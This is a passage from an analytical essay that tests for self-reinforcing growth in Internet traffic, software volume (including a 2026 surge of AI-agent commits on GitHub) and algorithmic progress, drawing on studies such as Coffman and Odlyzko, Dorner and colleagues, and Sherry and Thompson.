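The estimate for 1996 is rougher. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko started from the public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to each other. These handled about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all traffic stayed within one carrier and that 40 percent of the rest went through private connections, which would leave about 30 percent for the exchange points. From this they estimated a total of 1,800 terabytes a month. The carrier MCI reported 250 terabytes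 a month at the time, so if it had 20 to 30 percent of the market, the total was between 830 and 1,250. The table's figure of 1,500 for December is a reasonable compromise, but it could easily be wrong by half.

The missing year matters more for the question of feedback, because traffic that was feeding on itself should have doubled in less and less time during the burst. There are no figures between December 1994 and December 1996, so nobody can tell whether the growth rate rose, stayed constant, or was so high at first that most of the growth came in the first few months.

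### Did users and websites attract each other?

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example, since each new subscriber is someone else to call. The Web had an indirect network effect, in which more users gave companies a reason to create websites, and more websites gave people a reason to go online. Coffman and Odlyzko described this loop in 1998 and expected it to keep traffic growing.

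*The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, contains some evidence of the loop. It lists the number of hosts (computers connected to the Internet) and the number of registered domain names, which roughly indicates how many organisations wanted a website.

| Year to July | Growth in hosts | Growth in domain names |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
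| 1995 | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1996 | 1.9-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1997 | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

The acceleration in domain names peaked in the same period as the traffic burst, as one would expect from the loop. The number of hosts kept doubling about once a year. But domain names are an imperfect measure, because many early websites were little more than electronic brochures, and companies may have registered names simply because the Internet was fashionable.

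Coffman and Odlyzko give four related causes for the burst:

- Web browsers had become easy enough for ordinary people.
- Subscribers to closed online services such as AOL and CompuServe gained access to the Internet.
- Pictures replaced text, which raised transmission from a few hundred bits per second per connected user to a few thousand.
- Flat monthly fees tripled the time people spent online.

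The change from text to pictures would explain roughly a tenfold increase, and longer sessions a threefold increase. Together they would explain a 30-fold increase, leaving only a threefold increase for the number of users. But Coffman and Odlyzko reported in a 1998 article that AOL's customers tripled their time online over the year and a half after its flat fee began, which places most of that change after the burst. Without longer sessions, growth in the number of active users has to explain about a ninefold increase.

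Pictures and flat fees are one-time changes, not feedback loops. A network effect could have mattered most for growth in the number of users. *The Emerging Digital Economy* reports that fewer than 5 million Americans were online in 1993 and as many as 62 million in 1997.

Universities are a useful comparison because their staff and students already had fast connections. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, incoming Internet traffic grew 5.2-fold between November 1994 and November 1996, slightly more than doubling each year. Traffic on the Swiss academic network SWITCH and the Michigan network Merit also kept growing at about its usual rates. The Web came to account for much of Waterloo's traffic but caused nothing like the burst on the commercial backbones.

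University traffic did not surge, although it should have if a growing supply of websites had made every user consume much more. The burst in traffic therefore came mainly from new people getting online and from existing home users leaving text services. A loop in which users and websites each attracted more of the other probably sped this up, but the new browsers and companies already selling access to millions of homes had to come first. There is too little evidence to call the loop the main cause.

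### The dispute over Metcalfe's law

The potential strength of such a loop depends on how a network's value grows as people join. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for local networks, proposed that this value grows with the square of the number of users. A network of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190. If every pair is equally valuable, doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the network's value.

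In 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko cited Metcalfe's law as an explanation for the Internet's growth. In 2006 Odlyzko, with Bob Briscoe and Benjamin Tilly, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that the law was wrong because most people care about only a few of the possible connections. If your most valuable contact is worth 1 to you, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, all n contacts are worth about ln n. The whole network's value is then proportional to n × ln n.

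They also pointed out that large networks often refuse to connect with small ones on equal terms. Under Metcalfe's law, both should gain equally from connecting, because each gains the same number of new pairs. Under the n × ln n rule, the smaller network gains more, which fits this behaviour better. Metcalfe replied in 2013 with data from Facebook, whose revenue had grown roughly with the square of its number of users. But revenue is an uncertain measure of value to users, since it also rises when a company gets better at selling advertisements.

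If a network grows from 10 million to 40 million users, its value to each user quadruples under Metcalfe's law but rises by only 9 percent under the n × ln n rule. Both rules could produce faster-than-exponential growth if new users joined at a rate proportional to the network's total value, but the acceleration would be slight under the n × ln n rule.

The traffic figures do not support a strong, lasting feedback loop. Traffic rose 92-fold during the burst. If p had been 2 in the feedback equation, dA/dt = kA^p, the proportional growth rate would also have risen 92-fold. Instead, growth returned to about one doubling a year, which implies a p between 0.98 and 1.03. The figures don't refute Metcalfe's law, because the law concerns value, and a shrinking pool of potential users could have cancelled out a stronger network effect.

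### What ended the burst

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network engineers what they remembered. According to Odlyzko's summary of their replies, the 1997 slowdown was partly due to a shortage of capacity. Manufacturers did not yet have the routers and optical equipment that carriers needed, and local telephone companies were slow to provide lines.

The Internet could grow so quickly because it used telephone lines that already existed. At the end of 1994 it was tiny compared with the voice network. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, even the data that AT&T used to control and bill long-distance calls probably exceeded all the traffic on NSFNET. Once the Internet used up the spare capacity, carriers had to build more, and by early 1998 a new high-speed line took nearly a year to arrive.

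A shortage of capacity can explain why the burst of traffic growth stopped, but not why it never resumed after carriers added a great deal of capacity in 1997 and 1998. Traffic kept doubling only about once a year. Individual links followed the same pattern. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, weekday traffic from the United States rose by only about a fifth. The Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested transatlantic link at the end of that year. Its traffic rose by 42 percent between November and January, and growth then returned to its usual rate.

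Like the unexpected $10,000 in Yudkowsky's test for feedback, these upgrades caused a brief rise in the networks' level but no lasting change in their growth rate.

The other sources of the burst could not recur, because a household could come online and move from text to pictures only once. Traffic growth then depended on new uses for the Internet, such as the music-sharing service Napster. Within about a year of its appearance in 1999, Napster made up between a fifth and half of the reported traffic at several universities, but it did not push total traffic growth far beyond the usual range.

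### The myth of doubling every 100 days

Many people believed the burst had never ended. *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated in April 1998 that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year, and cited the carrier UUNET. Odlyzko traced the claim through a company's white paper to Mike O'Dell, a UUNET executive. He found that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNET's own network.

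A simple calculation refutes the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started with the 15 terabytes a month that NSFNET carried at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have raised this to about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, or about 1.5 megabits per second around the clock for each of 500 million people. Most users had modems that could transmit at most 0.028 megabits per second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

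The claim about UUNET's capacity fails a similar test. UUNET said in 2001 that it had enough of a certain type of high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If its capacity had grown eightfold every year since the end of 1994, it would have started with the equivalent of about one mile. (Odlyzko's slides, *Internet growth myths*, give an eighth of a mile because they count seven years of growth instead of six.)

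Experienced engineers at large carriers knew the claim was false, but few said so publicly. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the myth useful when asking for larger budgets. Meanwhile, the head of the fibre company Level 3 told investors that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not keep up. Companies built far more capacity than anyone needed, and Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to investors realising this.

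The episode also shows that growth in capacity can overstate growth in traffic. Between 1996 and 2001, capacity on SWITCH's transatlantic link grew by 165 percent a year, while traffic grew by 88 percent a year. Data networks often ran at a tenth of their capacity or less because users wanted quick responses, which require spare capacity.

### Growth since 2000

The Internet sped up the growth of communication as a whole even while its own growth rate stayed constant. At the end of 1997, American long-distance voice networks carried about 40,000 terabytes a month, and their traffic was growing by 8 percent a year. The Internet carried about 3,250 terabytes a month, growing by 100 percent a year. Combined traffic was growing by about 15 percent a year. By the end of 2000, the same two growth rates gave a combined rate of about 39 percent, because the Internet's share was much larger. A total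 can therefore grow faster than exponentially without any feedback, because its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it.

Coffman and Odlyzko expected Internet traffic to keep doubling every year throughout the 2000s. They compared this to Moore's law and noted that disks already held hundreds of times as much data as the backbones carried in a month. The forecast was wrong, and by 2015 growth had fallen to between 20 and 30 percent a year in industrialised countries, according to Odlyzko (2017) in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*. Growth in mobile data also slowed. US mobile traffic more than doubled in 2013 but grew by only 26 percent in 2014.

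Odlyzko found that technology was improving faster than demand, so capacity was not limiting the growth of traffic. That growth depends on what people want to do, and demand did not double every year. Nearly half of the world's population was already online, so the number of users could not keep doubling. Television was moving to the Internet slowly, and mobile devices had small screens, limited batteries and data caps. Many valuable services, such as text messages, need very little data.

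Growth in international capacity has slowed as well. According to TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks cables and networks, the Internet bandwidth available across national borders grew by 68 percent in 2008, 29 percent in 2021 and 23 percent in 2026, so its doubling time rose from 1.3 years to 3.3 years. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that bandwidth growth has been steady over the past four years. Traffic, which TeleGeography measures separately, grew by 24 percent a year over the same period.

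This is the opposite of the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found for bandwidth. The comparison is imperfect because they followed record-setting technologies, while TeleGeography adds up capacity in use. Its figures also leave out much of the growth in private networks. Large content companies and cloud providers increasingly use their own cables, and their networks are growing faster than the public Internet. Many services also store copies of popular files near their users, which reduces the need for international links.

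AI has so far had little effect on this capacity. Operators of public backbones told TeleGeography that they had seen no massive surge in traffic. Brodsky also cites a study by the network company AppLogic, which found that AI traffic on fixed networks grew by 90 percent in 2025 but was still negligible next to video and social media. If AI made up 1 percent of traffic and kept growing by 90 percent a year while other traffic grew by 23 percent, it would take more than ten years to reach half of the total.

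## The amount of software written

Software has fewer obstacles to feeding on itself than chips or networks do. It needs no factory, copying it costs almost nothing, and programmers use existing code to write new code. If a large stock of code makes programmers much more productive, explosive growth in the amount of software could have happened long ago.

### Tools for writing and reusing code

A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions for a processor. The first programmers wrote those instructions themselves. With IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957, they could write one line in place of many instructions. Programmers later used existing compilers to build new ones, by writing the new compilers in languages the existing ones could translate.

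Libraries, which are collections of code for common tasks, let programmers build on one another's work. Open-source licences allow anyone to use and change a program, and hosting sites such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008) made such programs easy to find. The newest tools are AI agents, which turn a written instruction into a finished change to a program.

Some of these tools reduce the amount of code people write. Someone who uses a library, for example, writes less than someone who starts from nothing. Reuse can therefore produce more useful software with fewer new lines, and when it does, the volume of code understates the loop.

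### Four studies of source code

In *The Total Growth of Open Source* (2008), Deshpande and Riehle followed 5,122 popular projects from 1995 to 2006. Their data came from Ohloh, a company that recorded how many lines each commit (a saved set of changes) added or removed. The total number of lines doubled every 12.5 months. When they excluded commits of more than 3,060 lines to limit the effect of copied code, the doubling time rose to 14.9 months.

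Both rates are probably too high. The sample consists of projects that were popular around 2007, so it leaves out projects that had been popular earlier and then faded, which makes the early totals too small. The curve behind the 12.5-month figure also implies 2.3 billion lines by the end of 2006, but the paper's chart only goes up to 1.2 billion, so growth must have been slower than the curve towards the end.

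Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2022) used the same database, by then called Open Hub, for *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, which covered 172,833 projects with data to the end of 2020. They confirmed exponential growth until about 2009. Additions then peaked at 184 million lines in April 2013, and by the end of 2020 they had fallen to their 2005 level. The stock of code was still growing, but by less each year.

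This decline may partly result from gaps in the data. Dorner and colleagues removed extreme values, which excluded 38 percent of all lines and the busiest projects, including Linux. About half of the projects on Open Hub had no activity data, and the researchers suspect that newer projects are under-represented.

Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, measured growth within projects. They analysed 2,118 of the more than 4,000 they collected, leaving out those that were empty, less than a year old or too irregular. The median project grew by 21 percent a year, which they give as a doubling about every 42 months, and the middle half grew by between 8 and 47 percent. Software outside the open-source world has grown at a similar pace. The F-4A fighter had 1,000 lines of code in 1960, and Hatton and colleagues put the F-35 at 5.7 million,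 which works out at 18 percent a year over 53 years.

In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) tried to separate original code from copies by counting each file only on its first appearance. They used Software Heritage, an archive that aims to preserve all public source code and held about 4 billion distinct files in 2018. The number of original files doubled about every 22 months and the number of original commits about every 30 months. Both grew at a steady rate from 1999 onwards.

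Estimates of how much software has been written depend heavily on whether copies are removed. Rousseau and colleagues cite a study of over 4 million GitHub projects in which almost 70 percent of the code consisted of exact copies of whole files. But Rousseau and colleagues define "original" loosely. Changing a single character turns a copy into a new file, so a file that programmers edit a hundred times counts as a hundred original files.

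### Why the results differ

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and Riehle | all lines in popular projects, 1995–2006 | doubling every 12.5 to 14.9 months |
| Dorner and colleagues | lines added each month, 1991–2020 | exponential until about 2009, falling after 2013 |
| Hatton and colleagues | lines in the median project | doubling about every 42 months |
| Rousseau and colleagues | distinct files, from 1999 | doubling about every 22 months |
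| Rousseau and colleagues | distinct commits, from 1999 | doubling about every 30 months |

Total code can grow much faster than any one project if people keep starting new projects. In Deshpande and Riehle's sample, the number of projects doubled every 13.9 months, about as fast as the code. In *A large-scale analysis of production effort changes in software projects*, Szabados (2024) studied 875 large GitHub projects and found that accumulated effort followed a quadratic curve in 73 percent of them, though a straight line also fit 41 percent. Quadratic growth corresponds to p = 0.5 in the feedback equation, so each doubling of a typical project's accumulated effort takes longer than the last, even as the total body of code grows.

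The conflict between Dorner's and Rousseau's findings is harder to resolve. Open Hub concentrates on collaborative open-source projects, while Software Heritage also holds personal websites, code examples and writing projects. Established open-source projects could have stagnated while everything else kept growing. Dorner and colleagues also suggest duplication as an explanation, but Rousseau and colleagues had already removed exact copies, so only edited copies could explain the difference.

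The Open Hub data offer a rough test of whether existing code sped up the writing of new code. Programmers had far more code to reuse in 2020 than in 2013. A strong feedback loop should have made each of them more productive, yet commits per contributor fell, as did the number of contributors. Better reuse may have reduced the need for new code, but the simplest explanation is that the number of programmers and the time they spent determined how much code they wrote.

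### The surge of 2026

GitHub is now the largest host of source code, so its counts are the best available measure of what happened when AI agents came into wide use. Published totals for roughly the same year, 2025, include 1 billion, 5 billion and 12.9 billion commits, so only figures from the same series are comparable. The lowest total comes from GitHub's own report for that year. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "commits" and "pushes" interchangeably, although one push can upload many commits.

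*Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports steady growth of about 19 percent a year before the surge. Figures for the surge come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting the change.

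| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, 2019 to 2025 (WIPO) | 1.7 billion to about 5 billion | 4 years |
| Commits, year to September 2025 to year to September 2026 | 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion | 8.5 months |
| Merged pull requests, 2024 to 2026 | 402 million to 1.3 billion | 14 months |

The logarithmic growth rate of commits therefore rose almost sixfold, from about 0.17 a year to 0.98. Most of the increase in merged pull requests also came in the last year. They averaged 43.2 million a month in GitHub's 2025 report, up 23 percent, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. The 2026 total works out to 108 million a month.

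Growth was fastest towards the end of the period. In August, GitHub announced that commits had doubled in four months. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) links the new peak in traffic to an outage. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. If these figures are taken literally, commits grew 2.5-fold between August and September.

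These monthly figures don't fit the yearly total. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that September's commits were more than five times those of a year earlier, which puts September 2025 below 1.5 billion. Suppose no month from October to April exceeded 1.5 billion, and no month from May to August exceeded 2.9 billion. The year could then have had at most

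7 × 1.5 + 4 × 2.9 + 7.4 = 29.5 billion

commits, well short of 34.3 billion. GitHub probably changed its counting method between announcements, and part of September's leap may come from that.

The surge is large even with this doubt. At 19 percent a year, commits would have taken about five and a half years to grow as much as they did in one, which makes this a discontinuity of about four and a half years. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold increase between September 2025 and September 2026, which would be a discontinuity of about nine years, just below AI Impacts' threshold of ten. One year of data can't show whether this is a one-time jump or a lasting change in the growth rate.

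Agents account for much of the increase. They started 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that other pull requests also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably came from agents too, because people are unlikely to have nearly doubled their own output in six months. GitHub can't detect every agent, so it calls its count of agent activity a minimum.

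### More code or more useful software?

Commits are a poor measure of work. In November 2018, one contributor to a project called BeagleBoard made as many as 453,380 commits, because someone had split a large change to a database and log files into tiny pieces. That is about three quarters of the commits Dorner and colleagues counted across all projects in their peak month, after removing such outliers. Automated commits also predate AI agents, and Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that bots already made most of the commits at Google.

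Merged pull requests are a better measure than commits, since someone or something has accepted the change. According to Tom's Hardware, they grew fourfold in the year that monthly commits grew sixfold. The number of commits per merged pull request therefore rose by about half, and at least that part of the growth in commits probably doesn't represent more software.

An accepted change isn't necessarily useful either. Suppose a project receives 80 proposed changes a week and its reviewers have time for 100. If agents raise that to 400 proposals, the reviewers can still check only 100, a quarter more than before, unless they spend less time on each or leave some of the checking to software. The number of skilled reviewers is very unlikely to have quadrupled in a year, so most of the additional merged changes must have received less human attention, or none.

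Project maintainers were complaining about the burden of reviewing code before the surge. An article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that review time had grown faster than the number of available reviewers, and that some maintainers spoke of "a denial of service attack on human attention". Agents' changes may also take longer to check, because about 87 percent of the pull requests they start affect several files, compared with 79 percent of the others.

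Some of the growth reached shared projects. Contributions to public open-source projects more than doubled in the year to September 2026. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) found that pushes and pull requests from one economy to public projects in another rose by 16 percent in a single quarter, before most of the surge. But this measure includes pull requests that maintainers reject, so more bad proposals would raise it too.

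Counting finished products would be a better test than counting repositories, because an abandoned experiment adds as much to a repository count as a successful application does. EconoTimes notes that GitHub's totals do not measure the quality or usefulness of software. GitHub gained 121 million repositories in 2025, bringing its total to 630 million, and most of them can't be products that anyone uses. Jay Parikh, an executive at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told developers in October that "completed work, not more code, is the output that matters".

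### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures about its engineers when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. The best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports less exactly as Claude writing 90 percent of its own code. Anthropic also reported that the code each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Measured from the middle of 2024, that is a doubling about every five months.

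The two figures are consistent only if Claude's share was well above 90 percent. If it were exactly 90 percent, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much code per day by hand as they contributed in 2024. Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent for them to be writing no more by hand than they did then.

If all of this code were as useful as the code of 2024, an engineer would now finish a year's work in about eight days. Nothing Anthropic has released suggests a gain of that size. Code now takes so little effort to produce that engineers have Claude write extra tests, temporary tools and several versions of the same program, all of which add lines. Some of that code is valuable, but not in proportion to its length. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, although a company's growth depends on much besides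 its engineers' output.

### A loop or an outside tool

Most programmers use AI agents that others built, and the code they produce with them, for an online shop for example, does nothing to improve those agents. GitHub noticed activity picking up around June 2026 and pointed to better models, better agent tools and the option of running agents in data centres, without saying how much each contributed. Outside money was also plentiful. Rojas puts companies' spending on AI coding this year at more than $34 billion.

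The earlier trend is further evidence against a loop driven by the volume of code. Feedback alone could explain the jump in growth from 0.17 to 0.98 a year only if p were about 2.7. With feedback that strong, the growth rate would also have risen about sixfold between 2019 and 2025, as the number of commits tripled, but it was steady.

Existing code helped make the agents possible, because AI developers train their models on large amounts of it. But public code had been accumulating for decades without such a surge, and it took a new kind of tool to turn that code into faster programming. In this respect, the surge is more like the arrival of electronic computers in the 1940s than like compound interest.

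A feedback loop is more plausible inside the companies that make the agents, since their engineers use Claude and similar models to build the next models. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That suggests the loop is not yet closed. Whether it closes depends on how much AI-written code speeds up AI research, which cannot be measured by counting lines of code.

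The surge had not ended by September 2026. Part of it is a one-time change, as when households first went online, because a programmer can switch from typing code to directing agents only once. But the number of agents doesn't depend on the number of programmers, so the volume of code can keep growing as long as someone pays for the computing. GitHub has already had to add 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in a year. For useful software, the tighter limit is likely to be the time people need to decide what to build and check the result, unless agents become reliable enough to take over that work.

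## Progress in algorithms

Programmers can make software faster by finding a better algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a problem). Suppose a task takes two billion operations on a computer that performs one billion a second. A new algorithm that needs only one billion operations would cut the time from two seconds to one, as would running the old algorithm on a computer twice as fast. The two gains multiply, so the new algorithm on the faster computer would take half a second.

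### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

The gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem. An example is the maximum subarray problem, which comes up in genetics. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find the consecutive stretch with the largest sum. The obvious method tries every start and end and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps for n numbers.

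*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) describes how quickly better methods followed. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon reduced the work to about n² steps. Within two years of the first solution, Shamos had found a method that splits the list into halves and takes only about n log n steps. In 1982 Kadane found a method that goes through the list once, keeping track of the best stretch that ends at the current number. The table shows how long each method takes at a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors.

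| Steps | 1,000 numbers | 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 second | 32 years |
| n² | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| n log n | 0.00001 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| n | 0.000001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

Five years of work brought a million-fold gain for a short list and a trillion-fold one for a long list. Hardware improved about 30,000-fold in thirty years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). At that pace, a trillion-fold gain would take 80 years.

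### How common the large steps were

The maximum subarray problem is an unusually favourable case. Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 "families" of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it reduced the growth in the number of steps, for example from n³ to n².

Around half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Most of those large gains came from replacing a method whose steps grow exponentially with the problem size, n, by one whose steps grow as a power of n. For a problem with 100 items, at a billion steps a second, 2^n steps would take about 40 trillion years and n³ steps a thousandth of a second, a difference that faster hardware could never have made up.

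The other families lie in between, and how they compare with hardware depends on problem size.

| Problem size | Median family's improvement (percent a year) | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 | 18 percent |
| 1 million | 15 | 30 percent |
| 1 billion | 28 | 43 percent |

Progress in hardware was smooth, but these algorithms improved in steps that Sherry and Thompson call "large, but infrequent". The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Between 1940 and 2019, a method that took n² steps had a 0.5 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that took n. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities does not work well here, because a family with one or two improvements has no earlier trend to extrapolate. Many of the improvements were equivalent to decades of hardware progress.

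These are probably the clearest jumps in the history of computing, but they did not feed on themselves. Sometimes one step quickly followed another. In 1971 Donald Knuth replaced an exponential method for building optimal binary search trees, which arrange data so that the most common searches are fast, with one that takes n³ steps. Hu and Tucker reached n log n the same year. Nobody has since found an exact method with a better growth rate. Kadane's method can't be beaten on growth rate, because any method has to read every number at least once. In both cases people did the research, and the new algorithm didn't help them find the next one.

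Improvements to algorithms became rarer as methods and computing power accumulated, whereas a field-wide feedback loop should have made them more frequent. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, that the easy discoveries had run out, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

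Sherry and Thompson surveyed only exact solutions and measured each method by its worst case. They left out approximate methods, which include most of modern AI, and gains from dividing work among processors. They also ignored constant factors, but this made little difference to the measured gains in the 65 percent of families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps.

### Smoother progress in six domains

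In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at programs in practical use, including game players, physics simulations and software for scheduling and planning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year.

Smooth averages can hide large jumps on individual problems. One of Grace's domains is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In a collection of historical results, the best program took 1,805 seconds on one such problem in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have needed 28 years to match that gain. Over the next five years the time fell only another 11-fold, to 0.01 seconds, so the jump did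 not set off faster progress. The person who compiled these results chose them to show fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware produced them.

Competition results are less selective. Between 2007 and 2011, the time needed to solve industrial and handcrafted problems fell by about 19 percent a year. It fell by 24 percent a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9 percent for those that had taken less than a second. If solving times fall faster for harder problems, progress on any one problem should slow down as it becomes easier, whereas in a self-reinforcing jump progress would speed up.

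Grace warns that her sample probably overstates typical progress, because people tend to publish figures for the algorithms that improve fastest. Sherry and Thompson found that half of all algorithm families barely improved, which supports her warning.

### Chess: linear or exponential?

Chess has one of the longest records of performance in AI. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace attributes roughly half of that gain to hardware. Over the same period, both computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially.

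In a 2018 post on Princeton's CITP blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten used this contrast to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. If exponential growth in inputs brings only linear growth in playing strength, perhaps exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its ability to design other machines. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence would grow with time T as T log T, barely faster than linearly. Felten found this very plausible but did not claim to know that machine design works like chess.

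Elo ratings describe only the gaps between players, but the argument treats them as a measure of how much ability a program has. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction about any game, so a rating twice as high doesn't mean a program is twice as good. Elo is also logarithmic, so a gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, each year, and by about 5,600 over thirty years.

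The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much research a designer gets done. Grace suggests measuring the output of a self-improving process in the same units as its input. In chess, that could mean measuring how much faster a computer would have to be for an old program to match a new one. Chess programmers use the rule of thumb that doubling processor speed adds about 60 rating points. If better methods add 25 points a year, they are equivalent to doubling speed about every 2.4 years, which is exponential progress.

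This removes Felten's main reason for expecting linear growth, but does not show that a feedback loop would accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research on chess programs produced about 0.83 doublings of efficiency. That is slightly below the 1 needed to sustain acceleration, though the estimate's uncertainty range extends above 1.

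In the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. At 50 points a year, a jump that large would be roughly 500 points, enough for the new program to score about 95 percent against the old one. A smaller jump occurred in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. The Swedish rating list switched to much faster computers at the same time, which added about 120 points on average, but two lists that kept the same hardware also showed a jump.

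It did not lead to faster progress either. Grace found almost no further gain by 2013, although strong open-source programs had become available for others to learn from. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading program of the time, said it owed much of its strength to two of these open-source programs. Sharing ideas clearly helped individual programmers, but the ratings do not show that it sped up progress overall.

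### AlexNet and the limits of a short record

AlexNet is the usual example of a sudden advance in AI. In 2012 this neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin. But AI Impacts found no sudden drop in the error rate equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, whether it used the rate itself, its logarithm or its inverse.

The trend before AlexNet is based on only two years of results. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4 percent in 2012, a gain of 9.4 points, which put it about three years ahead of that trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required 11 years of progress at once, or 26.4 points. Even a perfect program could not have achieved that, because only 25.8 points of error remained.

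On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year jump was possible, and AlexNet was only about four years ahead. But one year's improvement is too little to establish a trend on any scale, so we can't tell from this result whether AlexNet broke with the slower progress of the preceding decades.

Rapid progress in efficiency began with AlexNet. By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the computation needed had halved about every 15 months. Large numbers of researchers had turned to neural networks, which ran on graphics chips that had recently become fast enough.

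### Estimates for language models

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress in language models as the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

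Ho reviewed later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found rates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for recent years, including progress in training after the initial stage, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

One reason for the uncertainty is that direct comparisons often rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that developers with more computers may also have better methods, in which case the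 growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked instead what scores developers could reach with a fixed amount of computation for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. They fitted a curve to older models and tested it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks the curve still fit, with an error below 2 percent. In mathematics, the scores attainable with the same amount of pretraining computation kept rising. A general efficiency gain of several-fold a year should have raised scores on more of the benchmarks, so recent progress may have been quite uneven. The gains in mathematics may also come partly from computation spent after pretraining, which this method doesn't count.

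### A few changes that pay off at scale

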